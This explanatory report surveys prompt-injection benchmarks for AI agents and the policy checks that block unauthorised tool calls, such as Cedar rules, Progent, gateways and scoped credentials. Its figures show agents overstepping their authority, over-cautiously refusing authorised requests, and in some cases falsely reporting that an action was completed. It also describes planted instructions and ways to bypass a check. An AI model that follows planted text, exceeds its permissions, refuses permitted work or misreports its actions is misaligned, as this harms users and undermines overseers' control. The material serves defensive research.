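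These percentages are hard to compare over time because the benchmark keeps changing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Fable 5.1 card reports a rate of 4.8% for the same Opus 5. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and began testing with the classifiers that pass some requests to an older model.

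A more determined attacker does far better. For coding tasks, Gray Swan built Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures. It later trained a stronger version on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and allowed it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since real attackers can rarely practise on their target. The last column shows the effect of *probes*, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

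| Model, with extended thinking | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Stronger Shade attacker, share of attempts | The same, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

All the successful attacks behind Fable 5.1's 56.87% result came through an older model, Opus 4.8. A safety classifier passes requests that look like cyberattacks to Opus 4.8, and it did so for about 64% of requests in the test. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. The safeguard against cyberattacks had therefore increased the risk from injection, and Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact. A developer who chooses a model for its resistance to injection should find out which model will answer when a classifier intervenes.

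Results were better in the browser. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 environments, with ten attack attempts in each, and 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. None succeeded with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. Anthropic had developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they were not tailored to Fable 5.1 in the way that Shade's attacks were tailored to its scenarios.

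Later models have continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers but did worse than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a computer through its screen. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct injection and 97.13% for resisting indirect injection. Those scores come from OpenAI's own evaluation, so they can't be ranked against Anthropic's.

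Good scores may be partly due to tests that have become too easy. OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT-Red* (July 2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and it trained a model to find new attacks. PromptArmor, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, built a benchmark called *FrontierBreach* around long office tasks. It claims this is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

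Even a low attack success rate leaves some risk for people who run agents, because attacks are easy to repeat. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. Fable 5.1's attack success rate for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark was 0.1%. If that rate held for the email, about one in every thousand agents that summarised it would follow the planted instruction.

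## How often unchecked tool calls do harm

An agent that follows a planted instruction does damage only if the resulting tool call takes effect. In the shop, money leaves the account only if the harness runs the refund call and the payment service accepts it. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, objects that security tests often combine these steps into a single attack success rate. A low rate could then mean that the model didn't follow the instruction, or that it did and the service rejected the refund.

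### Compromise and consequence

Hagverdiyev measures the two events separately. Let *q* be the request that the model proposes, made up of an action, a resource and any further arguments, and let *t* be the user's task. The researcher writes down in advance which actions on which resources the task permits. *Compromise*, *C*(*q*, *t*), is 1 if the request falls outside that list and 0 otherwise. *Harm*, *H*(*q*, *p*, *t*), also depends on the policy *p* that the service applies:

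*H*(*q*, *p*, *t*) = *C*(*q*, *t*) × *E*(*q*, *p*)

Here *E* is 1 if the service executes the request under that policy and 0 if it doesn't. A stricter policy can lower *H*, but it cannot change *C*, because the policy applies only after the model has produced its output.

In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of `report.txt` and wants no file modified. The file contains an instruction to delete it, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, proposes the deletion, so *C* is 1. The service deletes the file if the credentials are broad, making *H* 1, but rejects the same request if they permit only reading `report.txt`, making *H* 0.

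Both measures are cruder than their names suggest. *C* includes mistakes that no attacker asked for. In a calendar scenario, the planted text told the model to share the user's project calendar, but Llama 3.1 8B instead asked to list a calendar called "project-1", which did not exist. That request was outside the task's authority, so it counts as a compromise. *H* counts executed requests regardless of the loss they cause, so reading a payroll file that the task did not cover scores the same as deleting a report.

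### Replaying one request under four sets of credentials

Policies are hard to compare because a model's outputs vary randomly between runs. If a tester runs the agent once under each policy, the model may propose a deletion in one run and a harmless read in the other, and the stricter policy may look good by chance. Averaging over many runs corrects for chance, but the result still depends on both the model and the policy.

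Hagverdiyev uses *paired replay* to isolate the effect of the policy. The model sees the task and the available tools, and fetches the document it needs. It reads the document, including the planted text, and proposes its next request. The test program saves this request and submits it unchanged to the service under each policy, restoring the service to the same starting state each time. For policies *p*₁ and *p*₀, the difference *H*(*q*, *p*₁, *t*) − *H*(*q*, *p*₀, *t*) can therefore only come from the policies.

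One of the four conditions used a broad credential, which was genuine and tied to the task but set no limit on actions or resources, much like the shop's payment credential. The other three restricted the agent to the permitted actions and resources. One of these did only that, another also made the sender prove possession of a private key, and the third sent each decision to a separate policy engine.

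The 128 scenarios cover files, calendars, mail and payments, with four attack goals in each area and eight variants of each goal. Hagverdiyev ran every scenario ten times on each of five local models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Discarding unusable outputs and the few runs in which the model never reached the planted text left 6,374 decisions.

| Model | Decisions | Requests outside the task | Executed with broad credentials | Executed, as share of decisions | Continued safely after a refusal |
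|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 595 of 636 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 484 of 522 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 491 of 629 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 83 of 154 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 113 of 113 |
| All | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 | 25.9% | 1,766 of 2,054 |

The models made requests outside the task in 32% of decisions, and the service with broad credentials executed 1,649 of those 2,054 requests, or about 80%. The other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as a calendar that did not exist. Gemma made more requests outside the task than Llama 3.1 8B, but the service executed fewer of them, so a single attack success rate would have made Gemma look like the safer model.

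The three restricted conditions executed none of the 2,054 requests. Hagverdiyev acknowledges that this result was expected. The service enforces the same list that defines a violation, so any working check must score zero. It was less certain that the restrictions would allow legitimate work, but no condition refused any of the 2,463 permitted tool requests that the models made after reading the planted text.

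The constant zero also removed the gain in precision that Hagverdiyev had hoped to show from pairing the results. If *X* is the result with broad credentials and *Y* the result with restricted ones, pairing normally helps because the two vary together, and the variance of *X* − *Y* falls as their covariance rises. When *Y* is always zero, the covariance is also zero, so the variance of *X* − *Y* is just that of *X*. In simulations, paired and separate sampling gave almost identical errors.

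### What the agent does after a refusal

An agent keeps running after a refusal and might try something worse, so Hagverdiyev gave each model one more decision. The continuation counted as safe if the model made a permitted request that succeeded, or made no further request. With the plain restricted credential, 86% of continuations were safe, ranging from 54% for Mistral to 100% for Qwen3. The service executed no harmful request at this stage. Some models repeated the refused request, and some produced output the test program could not use.

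A model can continue safely without finishing the user's task. After the service refused to delete `report.txt`, Gemma made no further request, but nobody scored whether the user got a summary. In a mail scenario, Llama 3.2 3B returned to the search it was supposed to run, but its final answer wasn't scored either.

Hagverdiyev tried to fill this gap with six tasks from AgentDojo, an established benchmark that scores task completion. Attacks using planted text succeeded in 11 of 24 runs under broad credentials and in none of 24 under restricted ones. The agent completed the user's task in 5 of the runs with broad credentials and 6 of those with restricted ones. Even without an attack, it did so in only 9 of 24 runs under each policy, so the test provides little evidence about whether restrictions prevent useful work.

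### How far the 80% carries over

The rate of compromise in this experiment is a poor guide to how often better models would be compromised. Hagverdiyev also ran the scenarios on two hosted models released in 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. In 487 usable decisions under attack, neither model made a request outside the task. The policies therefore had nothing to refuse, so these runs provide no evidence about enforcement. They aren't strong evidence of safety either, because the planted texts were simple and fixed.

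Better-disguised attacks work on many hosted models. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises a test of 27 models in which the planted text presented the dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 15 flagship models attempted the unauthorised call 19% of the time, and the 12 cheaper models 60%. Companies have a reason to use cheaper models for high-volume work such as support tickets, but the test did not establish which models they use.

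The 80% depends more on the service than on the model. A stronger model would probably raise it, because it would name a real calendar more often. Mellafe Zuvic also tested one fixed request, with and without a check, to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The agent framework LangChain executed the request by default on a simulated merchant system, while Mellafe Zuvic's own checking tool refused it.

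Restricting actions and resources also does not prevent some harm. If the shop's permission names the order as the resource and treats the destination account as only an argument, the diverted refund goes through and would not count as a compromise under Hagverdiyev's measure. The same is true when the agent makes a permitted payment twice, as it did in one of Hagverdiyev's pilot runs. In every scenario, a person had written the correct permissions beforehand, which is most of the work in a real deployment.

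### What the harness knows about a request

A policy check requires information about what the user is allowed to do, and sometimes also about who wrote the text that prompted the tool call. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SUDOBENCH*, looked for this information in the source code of OpenClaw and three related open-source projects as of 29 April 2026. All four projects are harnesses that connect a model to chat channels and tools.

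OpenClaw checks whether a message comes from the agent's owner, but uses the result only to restrict a few tools to the owner. The model receives only the text of the message. This is deliberate, since the project's security policy assumes "a personal assistant (one trusted operator)". NemoClaw inherits OpenClaw's behaviour and adds a list of chats that may reach the agent. SecLawAI puts the sender's Telegram first name, which users can change at any time, in front of each message. IronClaw keeps a stable identifier for each user to separate their data, but doesn't pass it to the model with the conversation.

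Siu and colleagues found no check in any of the four that compares a tool call with the user's scope or with the source of the content that caused it. Once a message enters the system, the model decides almost everything about what is allowed, without the information it needs.

Projects outside this family have the same gap. Mellafe Zuvic examined LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools or actions the model can use, but none checks the values in a call against a policy by default. A developer can add such a check to any of these systems, so the audits, which cover the software as supplied, cannot show how many companies run it without one.

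### The same request with different authority

Siu and colleagues then tested how well models decide when they do get the facts. Their benchmark, SudoBench, has 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair have the same user request, document and target tool. They differ only in one fact about authority, which makes the action right in one scenario and wrong in the other.

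In one pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, which include sending a client's contact list to a colleague. The agent should send the list in the half where the harness has verified that the firm's Head of Strategy wrote the memo, but not in the half where the author is an outsider whom the harness could not verify.

A third of the pairs work like this one. In another third, the user asks directly for an action that one employee is allowed to take and another isn't. In the rest, the request comes from a document written by a verified colleague, and the session's list of permissions either includes the action or doesn't. These pairs test whether a model mistakes trust in the author for permission to act.

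A model gets a *joint pass* only if it calls the tool in the authorised half and not in the other, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Siu and colleagues ran ten models under four conditions, which differ in what the model is told, and calculated results for a fifth, the *oracle*, from the records.

| Condition | What the model is told | Joint pass | Acted in neither half | Acted in both | Acted only in the wrong half |
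|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about authority | 5.8% | 34.4% | 55.2% | 4.7% |
| Source | Who wrote each tool result, and whether that is verified | 20.1% | 34.3% | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| Scopes | Which actions the session permits | 45.9% | 37.4% | 15.1% | 1.6% |
| Full | Both | 49.3% | 36.2% | 13.6% | 0.9% |
| Oracle | Both, and the harness blocks every unauthorised call | 62.9% | 37.1% | 0% | 0% |

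The 5.8% pass rate without context is due to chance. The model receives identical input in both halves of a pair, so it can pass only by answering the same input in two different ways. If it acts on that input with probability *p*, it passes with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and gets the pair exactly backwards with the same probability. The observed rates are close, at 5.8% for passing and 4.7% for getting the pair backwards. The no-context condition reproduces the four audited projects.

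Context made the models much better at refusing unauthorised requests, but barely better at carrying out authorised ones. With both kinds of information, they declined 86% of unauthorised requests and carried out 63% of authorised ones, compared with 40% and 61% with neither. In the pairs that depend on who wrote a document, six of the ten models did worse with both kinds than with source labels alone, mainly because they declined more requests they should have carried out.

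The score is also slightly generous because it counts any missing call as a refusal. A judge model reviewed a sample of 500 non-calls scored as correct and found that 10% had nothing to do with authority. In the most common of these cases, the model falsely reported that it had completed the action.

### Why blocking stops at 63%

The oracle is a hypothetical check that blocks every unauthorised call and no others. When the model acted in both halves of a pair, the oracle turns the pair into a pass, because only the authorised call remains. These pairs account for the whole gain, as 49.3% plus 13.6% is 62.9%. In the 0.9% of pairs where the model made only the unauthorised call, the oracle prevents the harm, but the authorised call is still missing.

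Policy rules cannot prevent the remaining failures, because a harness runs only the calls that a model returns. If the model returns a refusal instead of a call to send a contact list that the user is entitled to send, there is no call for the rules to permit or block.

How much a check helps therefore depends on how the model fails. Grok 4.20 carried out 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones, and its joint pass was 17.0%. With the oracle, its joint pass rose to 78.5%, the highest of the ten models. GPT-5.4 refused nearly all unauthorised requests but also two thirds of authorised ones, and its joint pass was 33.3% with or without the oracle. A developer who picks a model for its caution may get worse results than with a less cautious one once a reliable check is in place.

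Such a check would also make most of the context redundant. Without any information about authority, the models carried out 61.0% of authorised requests, so a perfect check would have scored 61.0% instead of 62.9%. The one large exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which carried out 32% of authorised requests without context and 60% with it.

Siu and colleagues had a judge model classify 500 of the failures on authorised requests. In 22%, the tested model objected that the material was sensitive, for instance because it was personnel data, without mentioning anyone's permissions. In 12%, it wrongly claimed that a permission was missing. The rest either had other causes, such as the model asking for clarification, or had too little surviving text to classify. With full context, 15% of the failures came from the test's limit of five turns, and excluding them raises the completion rate from 62.9%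 to 66.7%. The true ceiling for blocking is therefore probably a little above 63%. When the test was repeated with 45 pairs set in a hospital, the models still acted in neither half of the pair in 35% to 42% of cases.

The oracle is easier to build for pairs where the answer depends on the session's permissions, because it only has to look them up. When the answer depends on a document's author, the harness must track provenance to identify which content led to the call.

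A developer can put source labels and permissions in the prompt, but an attacker can forge them there. Siu and colleagues placed false labels or false grants of permission inside documents, below the genuine information from the harness. The models followed 25 of 300 forgeries. Six models followed none, while DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants. A check outside the model would have ignored all 300 forgeries.

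### Newer models

The SudoBench runs date from 24 April and 3 May 2026, and developers have since replaced several of the ten models. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models in October: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks modelled on 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Only the user's instructions set out the agent's permissions, and the sandbox blocks no calls.

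The agents did something the user had not authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and the harness. Giving the models more time to reason made no overall difference. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under planted instructions (17.6%). This difference fits developers' quick progress on injection tests and suggests that overstepping without an attacker has fallen less.

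These figures can't be compared with SudoBench's, because each task tempts the agent to overstep in a particular way. Three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, which may mean that newer models are more likely to act. But few of these tasks resemble a request for sensitive personnel data, where the older models held back. More than a third of the oversteps occurred in tasks where the unauthorised action caused no direct harm, such as reacting to a code change on the user's behalf.

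### From test rates to deployed agents

The chance that an attacker harms an agent's user is the product of three probabilities: that planted text reaches the model, that the model then proposes an unauthorised call, and that the call runs. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, the scenarios made the first nearly certain, the second was 32% and the third was 80%, so 26% of decisions did harm. Siu and colleagues study the second using stronger models, and their audit shows that some widely available software does almost nothing to lower the third. They did not execute any calls, so their results provide no estimate of harm.

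The studies strongly support putting a check between the model and the tool. Without one, a service executes most of the tool calls a compromised model issues, and a correct check blocks them without any change to the model. The studies also show that a check does not stop an agent from refusing legitimate work.

Neither study measures how often planted text reaches a working agent, and the amount of harm depends heavily on that rate. If the shop's agent were as easily fooled as the small models, the shop would lose a refund about every four months with one poisoned ticket a month, and 26 refunds a month with a hundred. The agent would also make mistakes that involve no attacker, at a rate that nobody has measured in ordinary use. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) introduces another benchmark of overstepping, but states that it is a stress test and not an estimate of prevalence.

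Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. They searched for known phrases, so they will have missed instructions in unfamiliar wording. Many of the instructions were nuisances, such as one telling visiting bots to return random numbers. In tests on 13 models, smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the instructions most often, up to 8% of the time. When the page kept its structure, the rate stayed near 1% or below. The share of web pages with planted instructions is a poor guide to the share of support tickets with them, because an attacker who wants a refund will write directly to the shop.

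*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public reports and separates real harm from demonstrations, much as Hagverdiyev separates consequence from compromise. It classes the Replit deletion as real harm and EchoLeak as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer from EchoLeak. Of the 336 reports in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm.

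That 24% is not a failure rate, because the registry doesn't count the agents that ran without trouble. The registry's contents also depend on who publishes, and removing one prolific website from the sources raises the 24% to 31%. In the full registry, 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations had a real victim, compared with 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker. This is presumably because failures without an attacker become public when somebody loses something.

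*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that companies also find many failures internally and do not report them. An operator could collect the missing figures with a harness that logged every proposed call, whether the policy permitted it and whether it ran. This would give the operator both of Hagverdiyev's measures for its own agent, but these studies describe no company with such a log.

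## Checking each tool call against fixed rules

A policy check can allow or deny each call the model proposes, or ask a person to decide. The simplest checks apply rules written in advance, so the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same result.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that developers can treat the LLM as untrusted and put the control in the software that runs its tool calls, because the LLM can affect the outside world only through that software. AWS considers two alternatives inadequate as the main control. Fixing every step in advance removes most of the uncertainty, but also most of the reason for using an LLM. Having a person confirm each step makes the agent less autonomous, and people tire of approving things.

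When a call is denied, the harness can give the model the reason in place of the tool's result, and the model can then propose something else. Asking a person to approve a call takes more care, because the agent might change the call after the person approves it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor that ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of the complete call, so changing any argument cancels the approval. If an employee approved a $180 refund to the customer's card, the agent could not use that approval to send the money to another account.

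### What the check knows

One commercial example is Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that controls how agents use tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release on 3 March. Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed, or describe them in English for a model to translate.

AWS sums up the inputs to a Cedar rule as who, what, which and when. "Who" is the principal, the user or program that makes the request. "What" is the action, here a call to a particular tool. "Which" is the resource, and "when" covers further conditions on the context, such as the call's arguments or the time of day. In AgentCore the resource is the *gateway*, a server between the agent and its tools, so a rule about one order or bank account has to test the call's arguments.

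Some of these inputs are more trustworthy than others. Facts about the principal come from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, but the arguments come from the model. AWS points out that a rule can reject any argument outside a set of permitted values. But a permitted value can still be false. One of AWS's examples forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old and reads the order date from the arguments. If the model supplied a later date, by mistake or because the customer lied to it, the rule would not block the refund.

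AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how the rules combine. Cedar denies a request if any `forbid` rule matches it, and allows it if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. It also denies a request that matches no rule, so a policy engine without rules denies everything, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* notes. The order of the rules makes no difference.

Under this arrangement, most mistakes lead to refusals. If a developer adds a tool but forgets to write a rule for it, the tool won't work, and somebody will soon notice. A security team can add a prohibition without reading every permission that colleagues have written. However, a careless prohibition can block legitimate work. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and a second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so no gold customer can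 get a refund. AWS has an analysis tool that detects such conflicts before the rules take effect.

The AgentCore gateway also applies the rules when an agent asks which tools exist, leaving out those that the rules would always deny. OverAct found that models use extra tools roughly in proportion to the number allowed, so this should reduce unnecessary calls as well as dangerous ones.

### A rule for refunds under $200

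The shop could write the following Cedar rule, modelled on AWS's refund example. The gateway's real identifier would be longer.

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop__issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("team") &&
  principal.getTag("team") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount < 200
};
```

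The rule lets a logged-in member of the support team issue refunds of less than $200 through the shop's gateway. It can check the user's team only if the harness passes on the employee's own login.

Suppose the model adds a zero and proposes a refund of $1,800. The amount fails the last condition and no other rule permits the call, so the gateway denies it.

Like Uchibeke's sample refund policy, the rule ignores the destination account, so the gateway allows a refund of $180 to the attacker. It would also allow the same refund ten times in a row, because the rule judges each call separately. (Rules over several actions need a record of earlier calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a newer language, Dogwood, that can express some of them.)

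A Cedar rule in AgentCore can't require the destination to match the account on the order record, because AgentCore evaluates the rule using only the principal, action, resource and context, none of which contains that record. The shop could instead remove the destination from the tool's arguments, so that `issue_refund` looks up the account itself, or add a check that reads the shop's database. It could also use the monitor described in *ToolFence* (2026), which can require an argument to appear in the output of a named tool from the same session. If the shop named `look_up_order`, the monitor would reject the attacker's account, which appeared only in the output of `read_ticket`. All three approaches would also prevent a customer whose card has expired from getting the refund on a new one.

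Small errors in a rule are easy to miss. AWS's example states that refunds are "limited to $500 or less", but the code beneath it tests for less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails.

### Early results from Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested rules of this kind when few products could apply them. Each Progent rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids the matching calls. As in Cedar, rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and a call that matches no rule is blocked.

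In the Progent paper's main example, an agent has to summarise a user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The current rules allow Slack messages to the user but don't allow sending email, so Progent blocks the forwarding call and returns the reason to the agent. The agent then posts the summary as asked.

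With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. An earlier defence did worse on AgentDojo in both security and utility because it ignored tools' arguments and could only allow or remove a whole tool. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped those attacks too.

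GPT-4o is now an old model, and the size of the improvement depends on how often attacks succeed without a defence. Only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without one, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%. The relative reduction was over 90% for both models. A developer using a more resistant model should expect a similar relative reduction but a much smaller absolute one.

In these tests an LLM wrote the rules for each task, and whether it writes good rules is a separate question from how well a check enforces them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) independently assesses Progent and finds that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

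A perfect security score may mean only that a policy permits nothing. Uchibeke ran a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, and the $5,000 prize went unclaimed. But the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so it would have blocked an honest customer's transfers too. The contest does show that the policy blocked transfers even after people had persuaded the model, which is the purpose of a check outside the model. It doesn't show how much useful work an agent can do under a strict policy.

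### The three requirements of a reference monitor

The idea of a reference monitor comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed that some users would be malicious and could run their own programs. It required that the mechanism deciding what each program may access check every access, be protected from tampering, and be small enough to verify.

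The panel then applied these requirements to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check whenever it worked on a user's behalf. If the operating system is counted as part of the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

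The panel argued that any program excused from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself meet the other two requirements. This applies to agents with a tool that runs scripts, because the policy check covers the single call to that tool but not each file the script deletes or each address it contacts. *Kairos* (2026) raises this objection to all monitors at the tool-call layer, since they record only the actions an agent declares. It proposes monitoring the host's inputs and outputs instead.

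Requiring every call to pass the check therefore means closing an agent's other routes to its tools. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor called ARM that does this by being the only connection between the model's client and the tool server. If the shop's harness also held the payment service's key, code running in the harness could contact the service directly, and ARM would never receive the request. Keeping the key beyond the check, where the harness cannot read it, closes that route. In 2026, several vendors, including Amazon, fixed flaws that let tools run without a genuine request from the model. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) covers one of them.

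How well a check resists tampering depends on what the agent can change. ARM runs in a separate process from the LLM, and the agent cannot edit ARM's rules or records. A check inside the agent's own program is weaker if the agent can write files or run code there, because a poisoned input might lead the agent to alter the check. Rules stored in a folder that a coding agent is allowed to edit have the same weakness.

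The last requirement is the hardest for a conventional agent framework, which contains far more code than anybody could verify. A separate monitor can be much smaller. *Agenra* (2026) puts the decision in a core written in Lean, a programming language that lets developers prove properties of their code. It proves some of the core's properties, but the proofs don't cover the surrounding Python code, the descriptions of data sources or the behaviour of the tools. The core also can't check whether a person was right to approve a call, only that they approved it.

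Cedar addresses the same requirement by having no loops and keeping no state between decisions. Evaluation therefore always finishes, and AWS's tools can analyse a set of rules mathematically, though the rules themselves can still be wrong.

### Where to put the check

A developer can put a policy check in the harness, at a gateway, in the agent's credential, or in the service that carries out the action.

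A check in the harness has access to the most information, because the harness holds the conversation and runs the agent's built-in tools. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a layer that modifies the software libraries an agent uses to contact its model. When the model's output contains a tool call, the modified library sends the call to a separate server and waits for a decision. The server extracts all the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns associated with known attacks, and then applies the operator's rules. It allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for up to five minutes while a person decides. The system works with 14 agent frameworks, and the developer adds only a line or two of code.

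AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that the researchers assembled. It also raised 6 false alarms on 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all on ordinary database queries that used "or". The perfect score is less impressive because the attacks used documented techniques, which the patterns were already designed to match. Yuan and colleagues accept that new variants may get through. Pattern matching would also miss the diverted refund, which contains no suspicious text.

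A check in the harness also works only when the harness calls it. AEGIS does not protect against calls made outside the libraries it modifies. Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport uses hooks that frameworks provide, so it depends on the framework always calling them.

A gateway is easier to manage across a company because one set of rules covers every agent that connects through it, and a security team can change the rules without touching the agents' code. AWS adds that checks scattered through many tools are hard to audit. But AgentCore's policies apply only to traffic that goes through its gateway. Progent's two versions show the trade-off. The proxy version requires no changes to the agent's code but misses built-in tools that don't use the external connection. The library version covers those tools too, but requires adding a few lines of code to each agent.

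Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can run either between an MCP client and its tool servers or through adapters for more than 20 agent frameworks. Microsoft (2026) released it as open-source software in April. It evaluates each call against rules in Cedar or one of two other formats and returns allow, deny or require approval. It also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model receives them, which addresses one source of poisoned input that a check on calls alone would miss. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit does not detect when the content of a permitted call is a hallucination, or when planted text has corrupted the agent's reasoning. For example, if the rules permit emails to customers, the toolkit allows an email about a refund that does not exist.

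*Scoped credentials* put the limit in the access token. The shop could give its agent a token that is valid only for refunds, or only for refunds on the order in the current ticket, and that expires when the ticket closes. The payment service then rejects any other request, even one that never passed through the harness or a gateway. A plain restricted credential was enough in Hagverdiyev's replay experiment. However, the service has to support the limits the shop needs. Many services offer tokens only for broad categories such as "payments", with no field for an order number.

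Uchibeke's passport is a signed document that lists an agent's capabilities, its spending limits and the web domains it may contact. It resembles a scoped credential, but the framework's hook checks it before each call, so the payment service does not need to understand it or even receive it. The signature prevents an agent from rewriting its own limits, but it does not help if the request reaches the payment service by another route.

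Checks in the tool's own service are the hardest to bypass, because every request has to go through it, including those from employees and other software. The shop's order system records which account paid for each order, so it can reject a refund to any other account. It usually has no record of what the employee asked for, so it couldn't stop the agent from refunding the $810 order when the customer meant the $180 one. A company that uses an outside payment provider can't add rules to the provider's software, but it can add them to its own `issue_refund` function, which calls the provider.

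For the shop, the account comparison belongs in `issue_refund` because it should apply to every refund, whoever requests it. The $200 limit depends on the employee, so it fits better at a gateway. A narrow credential is worth having in either case because it still works if someone misconfigures the gateway.

### Gates that raised task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that a component that can only block or delay calls increased the number of tasks an agent completed in simulated airline customer service. The tasks came from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. A written policy specifies which changes the airline permits, but the tools accept any well-formed call. If the agent cancels a booking that the policy protects, the tool still returns a success message. In 78% of a cheaper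 model's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error.

The researchers added four *gates*, short programs that examine a proposed change before it happens. A gate reads the current database, checks the call against one rule from the airline's policy, and either allows the call or rejects it and returns a reason. It makes no model calls and changes no records. One gate blocks cancellations that break the rules on fares, timing, insurance or completed flights. The other three cover baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent has not yet read.

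Without the gates, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini succeeded in 29.6% of 250 runs, five for each of 50 tasks. With them, it succeeded in 42.0%. A repeat with 750 new runs under each condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

Success rose because the benchmark judges each run by the final state of the database. A forbidden change makes the run fail, so a run can still succeed if the gate blocks the change. The gate also returns a reason for blocking the call, which may help the model find a permitted alternative. Reddy and colleagues did not separate these two effects or test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well.

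The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected at least one call. Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on those tasks and from 46.7% to 51.7% on the other 24, where the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without gates did so at most once. The cancellation gate reads the facts from the database, so the customer's false claims don't affect the result. A rule that took the date from the model's arguments, as in AWS's 90-day example, would not have protected against them.

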